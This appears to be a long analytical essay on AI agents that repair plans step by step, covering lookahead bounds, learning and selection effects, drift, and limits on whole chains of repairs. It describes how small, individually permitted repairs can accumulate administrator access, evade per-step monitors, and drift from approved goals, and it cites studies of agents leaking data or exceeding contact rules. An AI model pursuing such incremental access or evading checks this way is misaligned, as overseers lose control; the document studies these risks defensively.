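for some fixed number α above 0 and no higher than 1. In words, each action lowers the short-range prediction by at least a fraction α of what the action cost. Adding up these inequalities over the whole task makes the predictions in the middle cancel, which leaves

α × (total cost paid) ≤ W(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting state. W(s₀) covers only n steps, so it can't exceed V*(s₀), the lowest possible cost of the entire task. The controller therefore pays at most V*(s₀) ÷ α. If α is 0.8, that is at most 25% more than the best possible plan of any length.

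The bound requires that costs are never negative, that the controller's model is right, and that the inequality holds at every state the controller passes through. The controller may use an end-of-horizon score, but this simple version of the argument then requires that the score never overestimate the remaining cost. Grüne and Rantzer also cover systems that a controller can bring close to its target but not exactly onto it. In a talk summary, Grüne adds that engineers can derive such bounds from prior knowledge of how easy the system is to control, or from data they collect while the controller runs.

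For example, suppose that 64 folders require the owner's approval for every access, and that each step takes the executor one minute for every folder still restricted. In one step, the executor can join a broader access group, which opens half of the restricted folders, or the last one if only one is left. With a lookahead of three steps, it predicts a total of 64 + 32 + 16 = 112 minutes. After the first step, it predicts 32 + 16 + 8 = 56. The prediction has fallen by 56 minutes after a step that took 64, a ratio of 0.875, and the ratio never drops below that in later steps. The bound therefore guarantees that the executor will take at most about 14% more time than one with unlimited foresight.

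The executor actually spends 127 minutes, the lowest possible total, and after seven steps it has access to all 64 folders. It does not predict that result until it has opened 60 of them. Its scoring gave no credit for having access, but within three steps each increase in access saved at least as much time as it took to get.

The bound gives no guarantee for the eight-step route to administrator rights. Every step of that route takes five minutes, and the route saves time only at the end. Without an end-of-horizon score, the executor predicts 15 minutes for the next three steps before it starts, and 15 minutes again after the first step. The prediction has not fallen, so no α above 0 satisfies the inequality. A lookahead cap is thus a much better defence against power whose benefits come all at once than against power that brings small benefits along the way.

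Whether a short lookahead is enough for an executor depends partly on how its designers measure cost. *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2022) gives a guarantee in which the necessary lookahead depends on how quickly the best controller with unlimited lookahead would reduce its running costs. A robot engineer can use this to choose costs that make a short lookahead sufficient, which saves computation. In a repair system, the same change could make a cap on lookahead less restrictive even if the cap itself stayed the same.

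For some problems, the benefit of further lookahead also shrinks very fast. Breiten and Pfeiffer (2018), in *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method*, proved that for a class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, receding-horizon control approaches the exact solution exponentially as the horizon grows. In these problems the best course stays close to one fixed state most of the time, much as a long drive is mostly on the motorway. The score Breiten and Pfeiffer use at the end of the horizon comes from the calculation that finds this state. Software repairs rarely have this form, so the exponential rate probably doesn't carry over. But a score that identifies one good long-term position may still replace a lot of lookahead.

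### A memory that every repair updates

An executor with a poor score and a lookahead of one can still reach a distant goal if it corrects the score as it goes. Richard Korf introduced a simple way to do this in 1990. His algorithm, Learning Real-Time A* or LRTA*, is for agents that have to move before they can search a complete route. The agent keeps an estimate, h(s), of the cost of reaching the goal from each state s. Whenever it arrives in a state, it does the following:

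1. For each neighbouring state s′, calculate f(s′) = c(s, s′) + h(s′), the cost of moving there plus the estimated cost of going on to the goal.
2. If the lowest of these totals is higher than h(s), raise h(s) to that total.
3. Move to the neighbour with the lowest total.

The algorithm remembers only the estimates. It stores no route and no plan.

Suppose that four states, P, Q, R and the goal G, lie in a line, and a dead end, D, adjoins P on the other side. Every move costs 1, and the agent starts at P. The initial estimates of the cost to reach the goal are 2 for Q, 1 for R, and 0 for both G and D. These are all correct except the one for D, because D is four moves from the goal.

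Without the updates in step 2, the agent never arrives. At P, the total is 1 for D and 3 for Q, so it moves to D. From there it can only return to P, where the totals are the same as before, so it moves between P and D for ever. With the updates, it reaches the goal in five moves:

| Move | Totals for the neighbours | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. P to D | D: 1 + 0 = 1; Q: 1 + 2 = 3 | P becomes 1 |
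| 2. D to P | P: 1 + 1 = 2 | D becomes 2 |
| 3. P to Q | D: 1 + 2 = 3; Q: 1 + 2 = 3 | P becomes 3 |
| 4. Q to R | P: 1 + 3 = 4; R: 1 + 1 = 2 | Q stays at 2 |
| 5. R to G | Q: 1 + 2 = 3; G: 1 + 0 = 1 | R stays at 1 |

At the third move the two totals are equal, and the table assumes the agent chooses Q. If it chose D, it would make one more useless trip and arrive in seven moves. If the agent keeps its estimates, starts at P again and still chooses Q in a tie, it takes the shortest route, which is three moves.

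This works in general if there are finitely many states, every move has a positive cost, the agent can reach the goal from every state it might enter, and the initial estimates are never too high. Suppose the agent never reached the goal. The estimates only rise and never exceed the true costs, so they eventually stop changing. From then on, h(s) is at least the cost of the next move plus the estimate for the next state, so each move must take the agent to a state with a lower estimate. That can't continue forever among finitely many states, so the agent must reach the goal.

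For plan repair, P could be the migration with a full disk, D a form of compression that looks promising but frees nothing, and Q and R stages on the way to broader rights. An executor with this kind of memory does not have to rely on luck to find the eight-step route, as one that chose at random would, because each failure makes the options it has tried look worse and makes it more likely to try something else next.

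The search could still take a very long time. If ties are broken unluckily, the number of moves can grow faster than the number of states, and a company's computer systems have an enormous number of states. Each move is a real action, so a monitor has many chances to notice the search. But a language model might need far fewer attempts, because it can conclude from one refusal that similar requests will also fail.

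A designer could erase the executor's notes after each repair. This removes the estimates, but the changes that the repair made to the executor's surroundings remain. An open support ticket, an account created at step 7 or a membership in an access group still exists at step 11, and the next repair starts with it in place. Erasing the notes therefore works best if the system also revokes any access that the previous repair gained.

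### Selection by an outer loop

A chain of short repairs can lead toward a distant outcome even when the executor keeps no notes and its score covers only the near term. Developers often train or configure several versions of a system and keep the ones that do best. If they judge each version by how its migrations turned out, they may select for behaviour whose benefits come late, even though each version evaluates only its next step.

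Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a very simple game. At every step, an agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its opponent is its own previous choice. The rewards are:

| Previous choice | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers wanted the agents to be short-sighted, so they set the discount rate γ to 0. Such an agent should defect, so cooperation is a sign that it is giving up immediate reward for later reward.

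With ordinary training, the agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards were the same and each learner was as short-sighted as before. Learners that happened to cooperate collected the benefits of their earlier cooperation, so population-based training copied them.

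This can happen even when the outer loop measures performance over a short period. Krueger and colleagues used only the reward on the last step of each interval, and they saw cooperation even when an interval was one step long. They suggest that an agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so its present reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Q-learning, a different learning method, could make the same mistake with no outer loop. In three of five runs with γ at 0, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

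The researchers also simulated a service that recommends news articles. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the simulated users' interests faster and further. A recommender can raise its accuracy by making its audience more predictable. Only recommenders with accuracy above 60% showed the effect.

To prevent this, the researchers rotated the learners among several copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited whichever learner came next. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

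These are toy environments, and population-based training gives the outer loop unusually direct control because it copies the learners' parameters. But the mechanism needs only variation, copying and a measure of success that early investments can improve. A company that tries ten executors and keeps the one that finishes migrations soonest meets these conditions. This is true even if it trained all ten with MONA, the short-horizon method of Farquhar and colleagues, because MONA controls what each executor learns from its rewards, not which executor the company keeps. To reduce the problem, the company could withdraw all access between migrations, so that no executor benefits from rights it gained earlier. It could also reject any version that gained unnecessary access and compare speeds only among the rest.

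### Language models that act one step at a time

Experiments with language models suggest that step-by-step action works about as well as the guidance the steps share, and goes badly when the only guide is a misleading local score. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that could be answered by following links through a database of facts. The database always contained a correct path, and the models could see where each link led, so any failure came from how they chose. As the correct path grew longer, accuracy fell quickly when models picked each link by its immediate score and more slowly when they looked ahead.

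The researchers also built traps, links that looked best at first but led to poor results. They compared four ways of choosing:

| How the model chose | Took the trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Eight paths at once, ranked by the same scores | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Two steps of lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE, the researchers' own method | 17.8% | 29.7% |

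Considering more paths did not help with the traps, because all the paths had the same misleading score. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the strategies performed equally, and when they forced the trap, every strategy failed.

These results suggest that short-sighted choices rarely add up to a successful long course of action, but they don't show that a lookahead cap would prevent one. FLARE simulates only three steps ahead by default, then takes one action and plans again, so a cap of three would have permitted it. On the hardest of the three sets of questions, it raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8%. A language model helps by comparing the simulated paths, and its judgement may reflect what usually happens after the third step.

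Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on what lookahead can do by itself. Take a task of H steps in which no single reward is larger than R, and an agent that counts only the rewards of the next k steps. In the worst case, the agent falls short of the best possible total by at least

R × (H − 1) ÷ (k + 1), with the division rounded down

With 20 steps and a lookahead of three, the agent misses four rewards of the largest size. The proof uses a series of forks where both branches look identical for k steps, the length of the lookahead, and only one brings a reward at the next step. The agent can't tell the branches apart, so it chooses by a fixed preference, and in the proof it always chooses the wrong one.

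If the preference pointed the other way, the same agent would collect every reward, even though it would look no further ahead and would use the preference only to break ties. An executor could be in this position whenever asking for broader access and asking for a little space look equally good within three steps. A slight habit of asking for more would then settle every such repair in favor of broader access.

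Most language agents keep more than a tie-breaking habit from one step to the next. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that chose one tool call at a time with agents that wrote a complete plan and revised it only when a call failed. Across four language models and five sets of questions about databases and encyclopedia articles, planning one step at a time was not consistently more accurate. Agents that wrote complete plans typically used a third to half as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

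The single-step agents usually did about as well as those that planned further ahead, which is the more important result for a designer who hopes that shorter plans will limit what an agent can do. GPT-5-mini's accuracy with the two methods never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points. Both kinds of agent had the same information, because a single-step agent chooses each call after seeing the original question, which gives it a goal, and the full history of calls and results, which serves as its memory. However, the tasks were well defined and fairly short, and a model that writes down only one call may have planned several.

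On one set of questions, Gemini-3-Flash was 69.1% accurate when it chose one step at a time and 84.5% accurate with full plans. When choosing one step at a time, it also made the same call with the same details more than once in 29.3% of these questions, against 1.9% with full plans. This resembles the agent that moved between P and D. The history recorded that the call had failed, but the model did not rate the call any lower as a result. A record of past repairs helps a chain reach a distant goal only if the executor learns from it.

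### A million moves by agents that each make one

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest chain of this kind. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A solution with D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, a single model had to write out the whole solution, and the success rate fell to almost zero beyond five or six disks.

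Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each call received the disk positions, the previous move and a description of the overall strategy, and returned one move and the new positions. The system sampled answers for each move until one led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in these cases.

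Voting matters because even rare errors add up over a million moves. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a system that accepts the first answer has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. Requiring one answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

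Each call planned at most one move, but the chain completed a plan of over a million moves. The researchers put the strategy in every prompt to separate following a plan from inventing one. They add that language models propose this strategy most often when they are not given one. The run therefore shows that a chain of very short steps can carry out an extremely long plan that someone has supplied, but it is not evidence that such a chain would come up with the plan.

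Meyerson and colleagues think dividing work this finely benefits safety because a developer can restrict what each agent sees and affects, audit each step, and use small models that are less capable of harm. They also expect separate agents to find it harder to collude. This seems right when the shared instructions are fixed and a person has read them, as in the Hanoi puzzle. But if an executor writes notes for its own later repairs, a single line about always requesting the broadest access would reach every later repair as reliably as the Hanoi strategy reached every move.

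### How far 20 choices can steer

The amount of steering in a chain of repairs has an upper limit, measured in bits. Picking one of two equally likely options takes one bit, and picking one of eight takes three. An executor that chooses the best of eight possible repairs therefore adds at most three bits of selection per repair, or at most 60 bits over 20 repairs.

Sixty bits is enough to single out one chain from the 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, that the executor could have produced. The eight-step route to administrator rights, with ten possible actions at each step, is one of 10⁸ sequences, so specifying it takes about 27 bits. In principle, nine repairs could supply that many.

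The bits of selection add up to progress toward a goal only if the choices consistently favor that goal. Suppose the eight options at each repair change the executor's access by random amounts, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. If something selects for access every time, the best of eight adds 1.4 units on average, and 20 repairs add about 28. If the executor picks the fastest option instead, and speed is unrelated to access, there is just as much selection, but the gains and losses in access mostly cancel. The total change then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 4.5 units.

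In practice, speed and access are often related, because an executor with more rights has to ask less often. A chain of repairs can then tend towards greater access even if the repairs are scored only on time. The designer can also lower the maximum from 60 bits to 20 by offering the executor two pre-approved repairs instead of eight, and 20 bits are too few to specify the eight-step route.

### When a chain counts as a plan

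If an executor has gained broad access over 20 repairs, an investigator will want to know whether the repairs followed a plan, because the remedy depends on the answer. Removing a bad line from a notes file will not fix the problem if the access accumulated without a plan. Asking the executor may not settle the question, because it may not have represented the final result during any single repair.

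Repairs that follow a long-range plan should move in a consistent direction. The investigator should choose how to measure direction before looking at the results, since almost any chain will seem to have one in hindsight. If each repair were equally likely to increase or reduce access, 15 or more increases out of 20 would happen about 2% of the time. But ordinary repairs may well increase access more often than they reduce it, because people seldom ask for permissions to be removed. A fairer comparison is with similar repairs by an executor that has no shared notes and no history of selection.

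A run of similar failures could also push repairs in one direction, so the investigator should test how the chain responds to an obstacle. For example, the owner could refuse the self-renewing access at step 11 but provide enough space for the rest of the migration. An executor that was only trying to copy files would then have no reason to ask for that access again. If later repairs still seek it through a different administrator or a shared account, the chain is recovering from obstacles. The LRTA* agent passes this test when it leaves the dead end and goes around through Q, but fails if it can't update its estimates. The Hanoi run provides little evidence about recovery because no wrong move got through the vote.

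Finally, some part of the system must store the direction, and an investigator can look for it by changing one part at a time. The investigator can rerun the same failures on a copy of the system with the notes erased, with a different end-of-horizon score, or with an executor that nobody selected for its results. If the requests for access stop when the notes are erased, the notes held the plan. If the requests continue regardless of the score and notes but stop with a different executor, the direction is probably stored in the model itself, as a result of training or selection. If none of these changes affects the requests, the cause may be the failures themselves, each of which happened to require a little more access than the last.

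## How small departures accumulate without any plan

A chain of repairs can end far from the approved plan even though no score, memory or selection process steered it there. This accumulated, undirected departure is called *drift*. A limit on the size of each repair can still allow a lot of drift, because it usually compares each repair with the current plan, which already includes the earlier repairs.

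### A reference point that moves

Suppose the designer limits each repair to a plan distance of at most 2, where plan distance is the number of steps that appear in one plan but not the other. Call the approved plan P₀, the plan after one repair P₁, and so on up to P₂₀. The rule limits the distance between consecutive plans but does not directly limit the distance from P₀ to P₂₀.

An indirect limit comes from the triangle inequality, which holds for plan distance as it does for distances on a map. For any three plans P, Q and R,

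distance(P, R) ≤ distance(P, Q) + distance(Q, R)

To see why, take a step that is in P but not in R. If Q lacks the step, it counts towards the distance from P to Q. If Q contains it, it counts towards the distance from Q to R. The same reasoning covers a step that is in R but not in P, so every step that counts on the left also counts at least once on the right. Applying the inequality along the whole chain gives

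distance(P₀, P₂₀) ≤ distance(P₀, P₁) + … + distance(P₁₉, P₂₀) ≤ 20 × 2 = 40

The executor can reach this maximum. If each of the 20 approved steps fails when its turn comes and the executor replaces it with a different one, the final plan has 20 new steps and none of the approved ones. Its distance from the approved plan is 40, although no repair exceeded the limit of 2.

Small departures can accumulate even when they follow no consistent direction. Random gains and losses of access mostly cancel over a long chain of repairs, but random changes to a plan do not, because thousands of commands could replace an approved step and only one would restore it. The plan therefore tends to move further from the approved version with every repair.

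If the designer measured every repair from P₀ instead, the distance could never exceed 2, however many repairs the executor made. Control engineers face the same choice. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) studies systems in which a pilot and an automatic assistant share control, and a safety filter limits what the assistant may add. In one test, a fault made the assistant's command grow steadily. An earlier filter calculated its limits from the system's actual state, so the limits shifted as the faulty command moved that state, and the command kept growing. The newer filter calculated its limits from a baseline state that the fault could not affect, and it pushed the assistance towards zero.

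### Five reasonable repairs

The approved migration should end with complete, checked records on the new server, no leftover access, and the old server switched off. Suppose that five of its steps fail:

| Failed step | Cause | Repair | Distance from the approved plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Copy a batch of files | The storage is full | Send the batch in compressed form | 2 |
| 10. Build a search index on the new server | The indexing program can't read compressed files | Link to the old server's index | 4 |
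| 12. Create a temporary account for copying | The new server has reached its limit on accounts | Give the backup account the same rights | 6 |
| 15. Compare every copy with the original | Unpacking the files takes too long | Compare one file in ten | 8 |
| 20. Switch off the old server | The new server needs its index | Leave it on | 9 |

Step 18 of the plan is to delete the temporary account. No such account exists, so the executor moves on, and the backup account keeps its new rights.

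Each repair changes the current plan by at most 2, and 15 of the 20 approved steps remain. But the company now has two servers to run, a search function that depends on the server it meant to retire, and thousands of unchecked files. The repair at step 12 also left the backup account with standing access that nobody wanted it to have, which makes that repair power-seeking whatever the motive.

Three of the five repairs deal with problems caused by the compression at step 7. Without it, the indexing program could have read the original files, the full comparison would have finished in time, and the new server would not have needed the old index. A short lookahead can make drift worse, and the cap of three contributed to it here. At step 7 the executor could predict the results of steps 7, 8 and 9, but not that compression would make step 10 fail. With a lookahead of four, it might have asked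 the owner for space and avoided most of the chain of repairs.

### Safe-looking steps that end in a violation

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to measure how often this kind of accumulation ends in harm. They define safety drift as a sequence of actions that each look safe in their immediate context but together produce an unsafe outcome. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads emails that contain personal details, saves them to a working file, and sends the summary, along with the raw customer data, through an external email service.

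They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, five to ten times each, for a total of 357 runs. A run had about eight steps on average. After every step, they recorded a cumulative state with three parts:

| Part of the state | Possible values, from lowest to highest risk |
|---|---|
| Data the agent has accessed | None, public, internal, sensitive, credentials |
| Most powerful tool it has used | Reading, writing files, running code, using the network |
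| Whether its actions can be undone | Fully, partly, not at all |

The values for data and tools can only rise during a run. Twelve rules convert the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. A run reaches the violated level when the agent has accessed sensitive data or credentials, has used the network, and has done something irreversible. It then stays there, because an action such as sending an email can't be undone.

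| Type of task | Runs | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 | 3% |

The type of task also affected how soon violations followed the early signs. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In debugging and system administration, the chance was below 5% at every level.

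The researchers tested a smaller model, Claude Haiku, as a judge on 72 of the runs, giving it one step at a time. It caught 52.6% of the violations (20 of 38) and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe runs. When they also gave it the three most recent actions, it caught 57.9%, but false alarms rose to 47.1%. The researchers' own monitor, which tracks the cumulative state and allows for the type of task, caught 94.7% and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs.

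### How much the violation rates show

These rates describe tasks that the researchers designed to contain opportunities for drift, so they are not estimates for ordinary office work. The labels are a more serious problem. Fixed rules about tools and files labelled 85% of the steps, and Claude Haiku labelled the rest. The rules can detect that an agent sent an email after reading a sensitive file, but not what the email said. They would still record a violation if the agent removed every private detail before replying to a client.

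A communication task that requires both a sensitive file and an email will almost always be counted as a violation, which may explain the rate of 100%. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their labels may inflate the rate for these tasks. The labels also weaken the test of the judge, because some of the 18 violations it missed may have been harmless emails. A small check with 19 runs of Claude Haiku as the agent gave similar rates, but that would be expected if the labels mostly reflect which tools a task needs.

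The count also doesn't match the definition of safety drift, which requires every step to look safe on its own. The labels record only whether a run reached the violated level. In the 20 violating runs that the judge caught, it flagged at least one individual step, so by its standard those runs were not drift. The 18 that it missed come closer to the definition.

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. This result follows from the design of their model, in which a violation is permanent and an agent at any lower level always has some chance of moving closer to one. At the critical level, the chance of a violation is about 7% per step, so an agent would have less than a 0.1% chance of lasting another 100 steps without one. As the researchers point out, real agents finish their tasks and stop. Of the 357 runs, 171 ended without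 a violation. An agent with no network tool could never commit one, because under the rules a violation requires use of the network.

The state does not include permissions, so an agent that collected administrator rights over 20 repairs would count as violating only if it also sent sensitive data over the network. The 4% rate in system administration therefore provides little reassurance about power-seeking. The study gives reasonable evidence that a checker needs to know what came before each step, but much less evidence about how often executors drift.

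### Drift away from a goal

Other experiments compare an agent's behaviour with the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use "goal drift" for an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They put language models in charge of a simulated share portfolio, with instructions to minimise carbon emissions, for example. News articles and emails then made the case for profit, without ever telling the agent to change its goal. The score compares two runs:

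goal drift = (share of budget spent on the right stocks without pressure) − (the same share with pressure)

If the agent spends 80% of its budget on low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Negative results count as zero. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93, depending on the model and the goal. Scores fell sharply when the instructions told the agent to ignore everything else.

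In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while to cut emissions later, then return to its original goal. The agents often bought the right stocks again but failed to sell the wrong ones, and they consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. The backup account in the migration is similar, because the executor returned to the approved steps without giving up what it had gained while away from them.

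Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Agents drifted little when a long stretch of meaningless text separated the instructions from the decisions. They drifted more when the history was filled with examples of the agent giving nonsensical replies, which suggests that agents copy patterns from their own past behaviour. However, most of the correlations used to support this explanation were not statistically significant.

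Newer models drift less on the same test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure in any model they tested except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest. But when newer models took over a portfolio after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Each repair in a chain likewise starts from a history shaped by earlier repairs, so an executor that handles the first failure well may handle the tenth badly.

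Good behaviour early in a run can also be a poor guide to behaviour later in the same run. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a standing rule and 12 requests in a row. One rule was to save time by reusing an earlier login check, while comments in the code gave reasons to check again. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at the start and broke it in every run by the ninth request. The agents mostly drifted towards security and privacy, and were much better at keeping rules that protected those values. Drift can therefore make an agent more cautious than its instructions require, but the agent still departs from what someone authorised.

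These experiments mostly applied pressure in one direction, so they measure how firmly an agent holds to a goal, which is slightly different from how unrelated repairs add up. Still, ordinary work can also apply steady pressure. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated an asset management firm whose agent sends quarterly updates to clients. Only 14 of the 415 contacts were eligible. A manager repeatedly asked for more recipients but never gave permission to relax the rules.

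After six such messages, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated who was eligible, and in 13 of 15 when they described the job only vaguely. In the worst run, it wrote to 220 people. Even with clear instructions, it widened its search beyond the eligible clients in all 15 runs, so a reviewer who looked only at sent emails would have missed most of the early departures. The results come mainly from one model and one invented firm, but they suggest that an executor is much more likely to cross a limit when the evaluator takes it for granted instead of writing it into the plan.

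### Long runs that stay on task

The most recent evidence on forgetfulness is more reassuring. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build 3D browser games from scratch, using around a thousand model calls per game. A language model reviewed samples of the agents' operations and judged that 96–100% still served the task. Agents followed their initial plans slightly less closely near the end. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol kept to its plan in 91.4% of the operations sampled from the last quarter, down from 100% in the first half. Nearly all of the operations outside the plan still served the goal, and many of them carried out additions that someone had approved after the agent wrote its plan. Bai and colleagues describe this as adaptation rather than drift.

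That seems a fair description of the games, but the five migration repairs would also score high on this measure. The reviewer asked whether each operation served the current goal, including changes approved along the way. Compressing files, linking to an index and checking a sample all serve the migration. The score for each operation can therefore stay near 100% while the combined result moves away from the approved one.

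There is no agreed test for telling adaptation from drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that breaking a large task into smaller goals and adjusting them along the way blurs the line between the two. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that goal drift is harder to catch than an error or a repeated action because it emerges gradually from actions that are plausible at the time.

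Some failures are sudden, though. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. An overseer who watches only for slow change could miss such a failure.

### Other meanings of "drift"

Several other papers from 2026 use similar terms for different problems. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) apply "safety drift" to agents that refuse a request in words and then carry it out. Their study used only four tasks. In one run, an agent called deleting a patient's record unethical, read the database several times, and then tried to run code to delete it. The attempted deletion was plainly wrong in itself, so a judge that saw one step at a time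 could have caught it.

The term "drift" can also refer to changes inside a model. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) measures how far fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use, shifts a model's internal activity in directions linked to safety. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) also considers changes to the model's parameters, and argues that restricting only the parameters or only the activity still leaves room for harmful outputs. An executor could drift over a chain of repairs even if its parameters stay the same throughout.

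"Constraint drift" usually refers to a rule that stops working. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for safety rules that weaken as they pass between agents, memories and tools. In one example, a ban on deleting anything outside a certain folder turns into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) uses it for a model that follows its constraints less closely as a conversation goes on, even though it can sometimes still repeat them accurately. Either problem could contribute to drift during plan repair, but the drift across the five repairs to the migration required neither, because the executor could have remembered and followed every rule it had.

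### Approval of the parts and of the whole

The company approved a 20-step plan and a rule that let the executor make small repairs. An evaluator examined the plan, but nobody examined all the results the rule could produce, which after 20 repairs include plans with no approved steps left. The rule therefore permitted every repair in the migration, even though nobody had approved the outcome.

An evaluator approves a plan because of what they expect it to achieve, and here nobody had any expectation about the combined result of the repairs. The argument that people who accept a rule accept whatever it allows is therefore less convincing as a point about approval than as one about blame. It has some force about blame because the executor did nothing forbidden, so responsibility falls more naturally on whoever limited each repair without considering the total.

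Asking a person to approve each repair would not completely solve this. A manager who would have rejected a 20-day delay at the start might still approve 20 one-day delays. Repairs can also be acceptable separately but not together. For example, it is sensible to use the old server's index if that server will stay on, or to switch the server off if nothing depends on it, but not to do both.

The choices also narrow as the chain goes on. At step 20, the manager can only leave the old server running or lose the search function. A manager who agrees to leave it on may do so only to avoid losing search, and may not have chosen it over the original plan.

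If different people approve different repairs, each may see only a small, reasonable request. Li and colleagues make a similar point about systems with several agents, where every agent can appear to comply while a safety rule no longer governs the action that matters. They also describe "accountability drift", in which a log records an action but not the authority or evidence behind it. In the migration, a log might show that the backup account received copying rights at step 12 and that someone approved this. An auditor would also need to know that these rights replaced a temporary account, and that the approved plan would have ended them at step 18.

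## Limits on the whole chain of repairs

Even when each repair is limited, the plan can drift as repairs accumulate, so a designer who worries about this has to limit the whole chain. The five reasonable repairs to the migration are a useful test of such limits.

### A distance budget from the approved plan

A designer can set one plan-distance budget for the whole execution. If the budget limits distance from the approved plan, earlier repairs can't move the reference point. In the migration, the distances after successive repairs were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. With a budget of 4, the executor could send a compressed batch and link to the old server's index. Giving the backup account new rights at step 12 would raise the distance to 6, so the executor would have to stop and ask.

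The count must include steps that the executor has already carried out. If the designer compared only the remaining steps, the executor could add the first two steps towards administrator rights and carry them out, and the remaining plan would then match the approved one again. Four such repairs would complete the eight-step route without the distance exceeding 2. If completed steps count, the executor uses up the budget of 4 halfway along the route.

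The drawback is that trivial repairs use as much of the budget as important ones. After two harmless substitutions early on, the executor must stop at the next failure, whatever repair it would need. Even revoking an unneeded permission adds to the distance, because it is an extra step.

A plan can also stay close to the approved one in steps while differing greatly in effect:

| Change to the approved plan | Plan distance | Result |
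|---|---|---|
| Compress and later unpack each of five batches | 10 | The same as in the approved plan |
| Leave out the step that deletes the temporary account | 1 | The account keeps its access |
| Leave out the comparison of copies with originals | 1 | Nobody knows whether the copies are good |
| Copy one batch to a public folder instead of a private one | 2 | Anyone can read the records |

A budget of 4 would reject the first change but accept the other three together. A designer could give more weight to steps that affect permissions, checks or where data is sent. Most of the protection would then come from the list of those steps, and a designer with a good list could limit their effects directly.

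### Rejoining the plan at a milestone

Another rule lets the executor depart from the plan but requires it to return to it by a named milestone. Suppose the company sets a milestone after step 10 that requires the new server to hold readable files and its own search index. Linking to the old server's index would not meet this requirement. The executor would have to unpack the files and build the index, or stop. If it unpacked them, the later problems with comparing files and switching off the old server would not arise.

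Perseverance, NASA's Mars 2020 rover, works under a similar condition. Operators set how much battery charge must remain when the next plan takes over (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). Until then, the rover's planning software has some freedom over how it uses energy.

A milestone needs conditions on what must be absent as well as present. The regressed states that Babli and colleagues use contain only what later steps require. An executor with unneeded administrator rights would satisfy those conditions, because extra rights don't prevent any later step. The company would have to add a condition that no account may hold permissions the approved plan doesn't include.

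Even then, the rule does not restrict what happens between milestones. An executor could acquire broad access after step 10, read records it had no reason to read, and give up the access before the next check. Requiring the executor to rejoin the plan can also waste work. If the company had since bought a search service that reads compressed files, unpacking them all to satisfy the milestone would achieve nothing.

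### Fresh approval after a set number of repairs

A limit on the number of repairs works even without a good way to measure them. With a limit of three, the migration would stop at step 15, when the executor tried to make its fourth repair. The backup account would already have its new rights, but a reviewer could still restore the full comparison of files.

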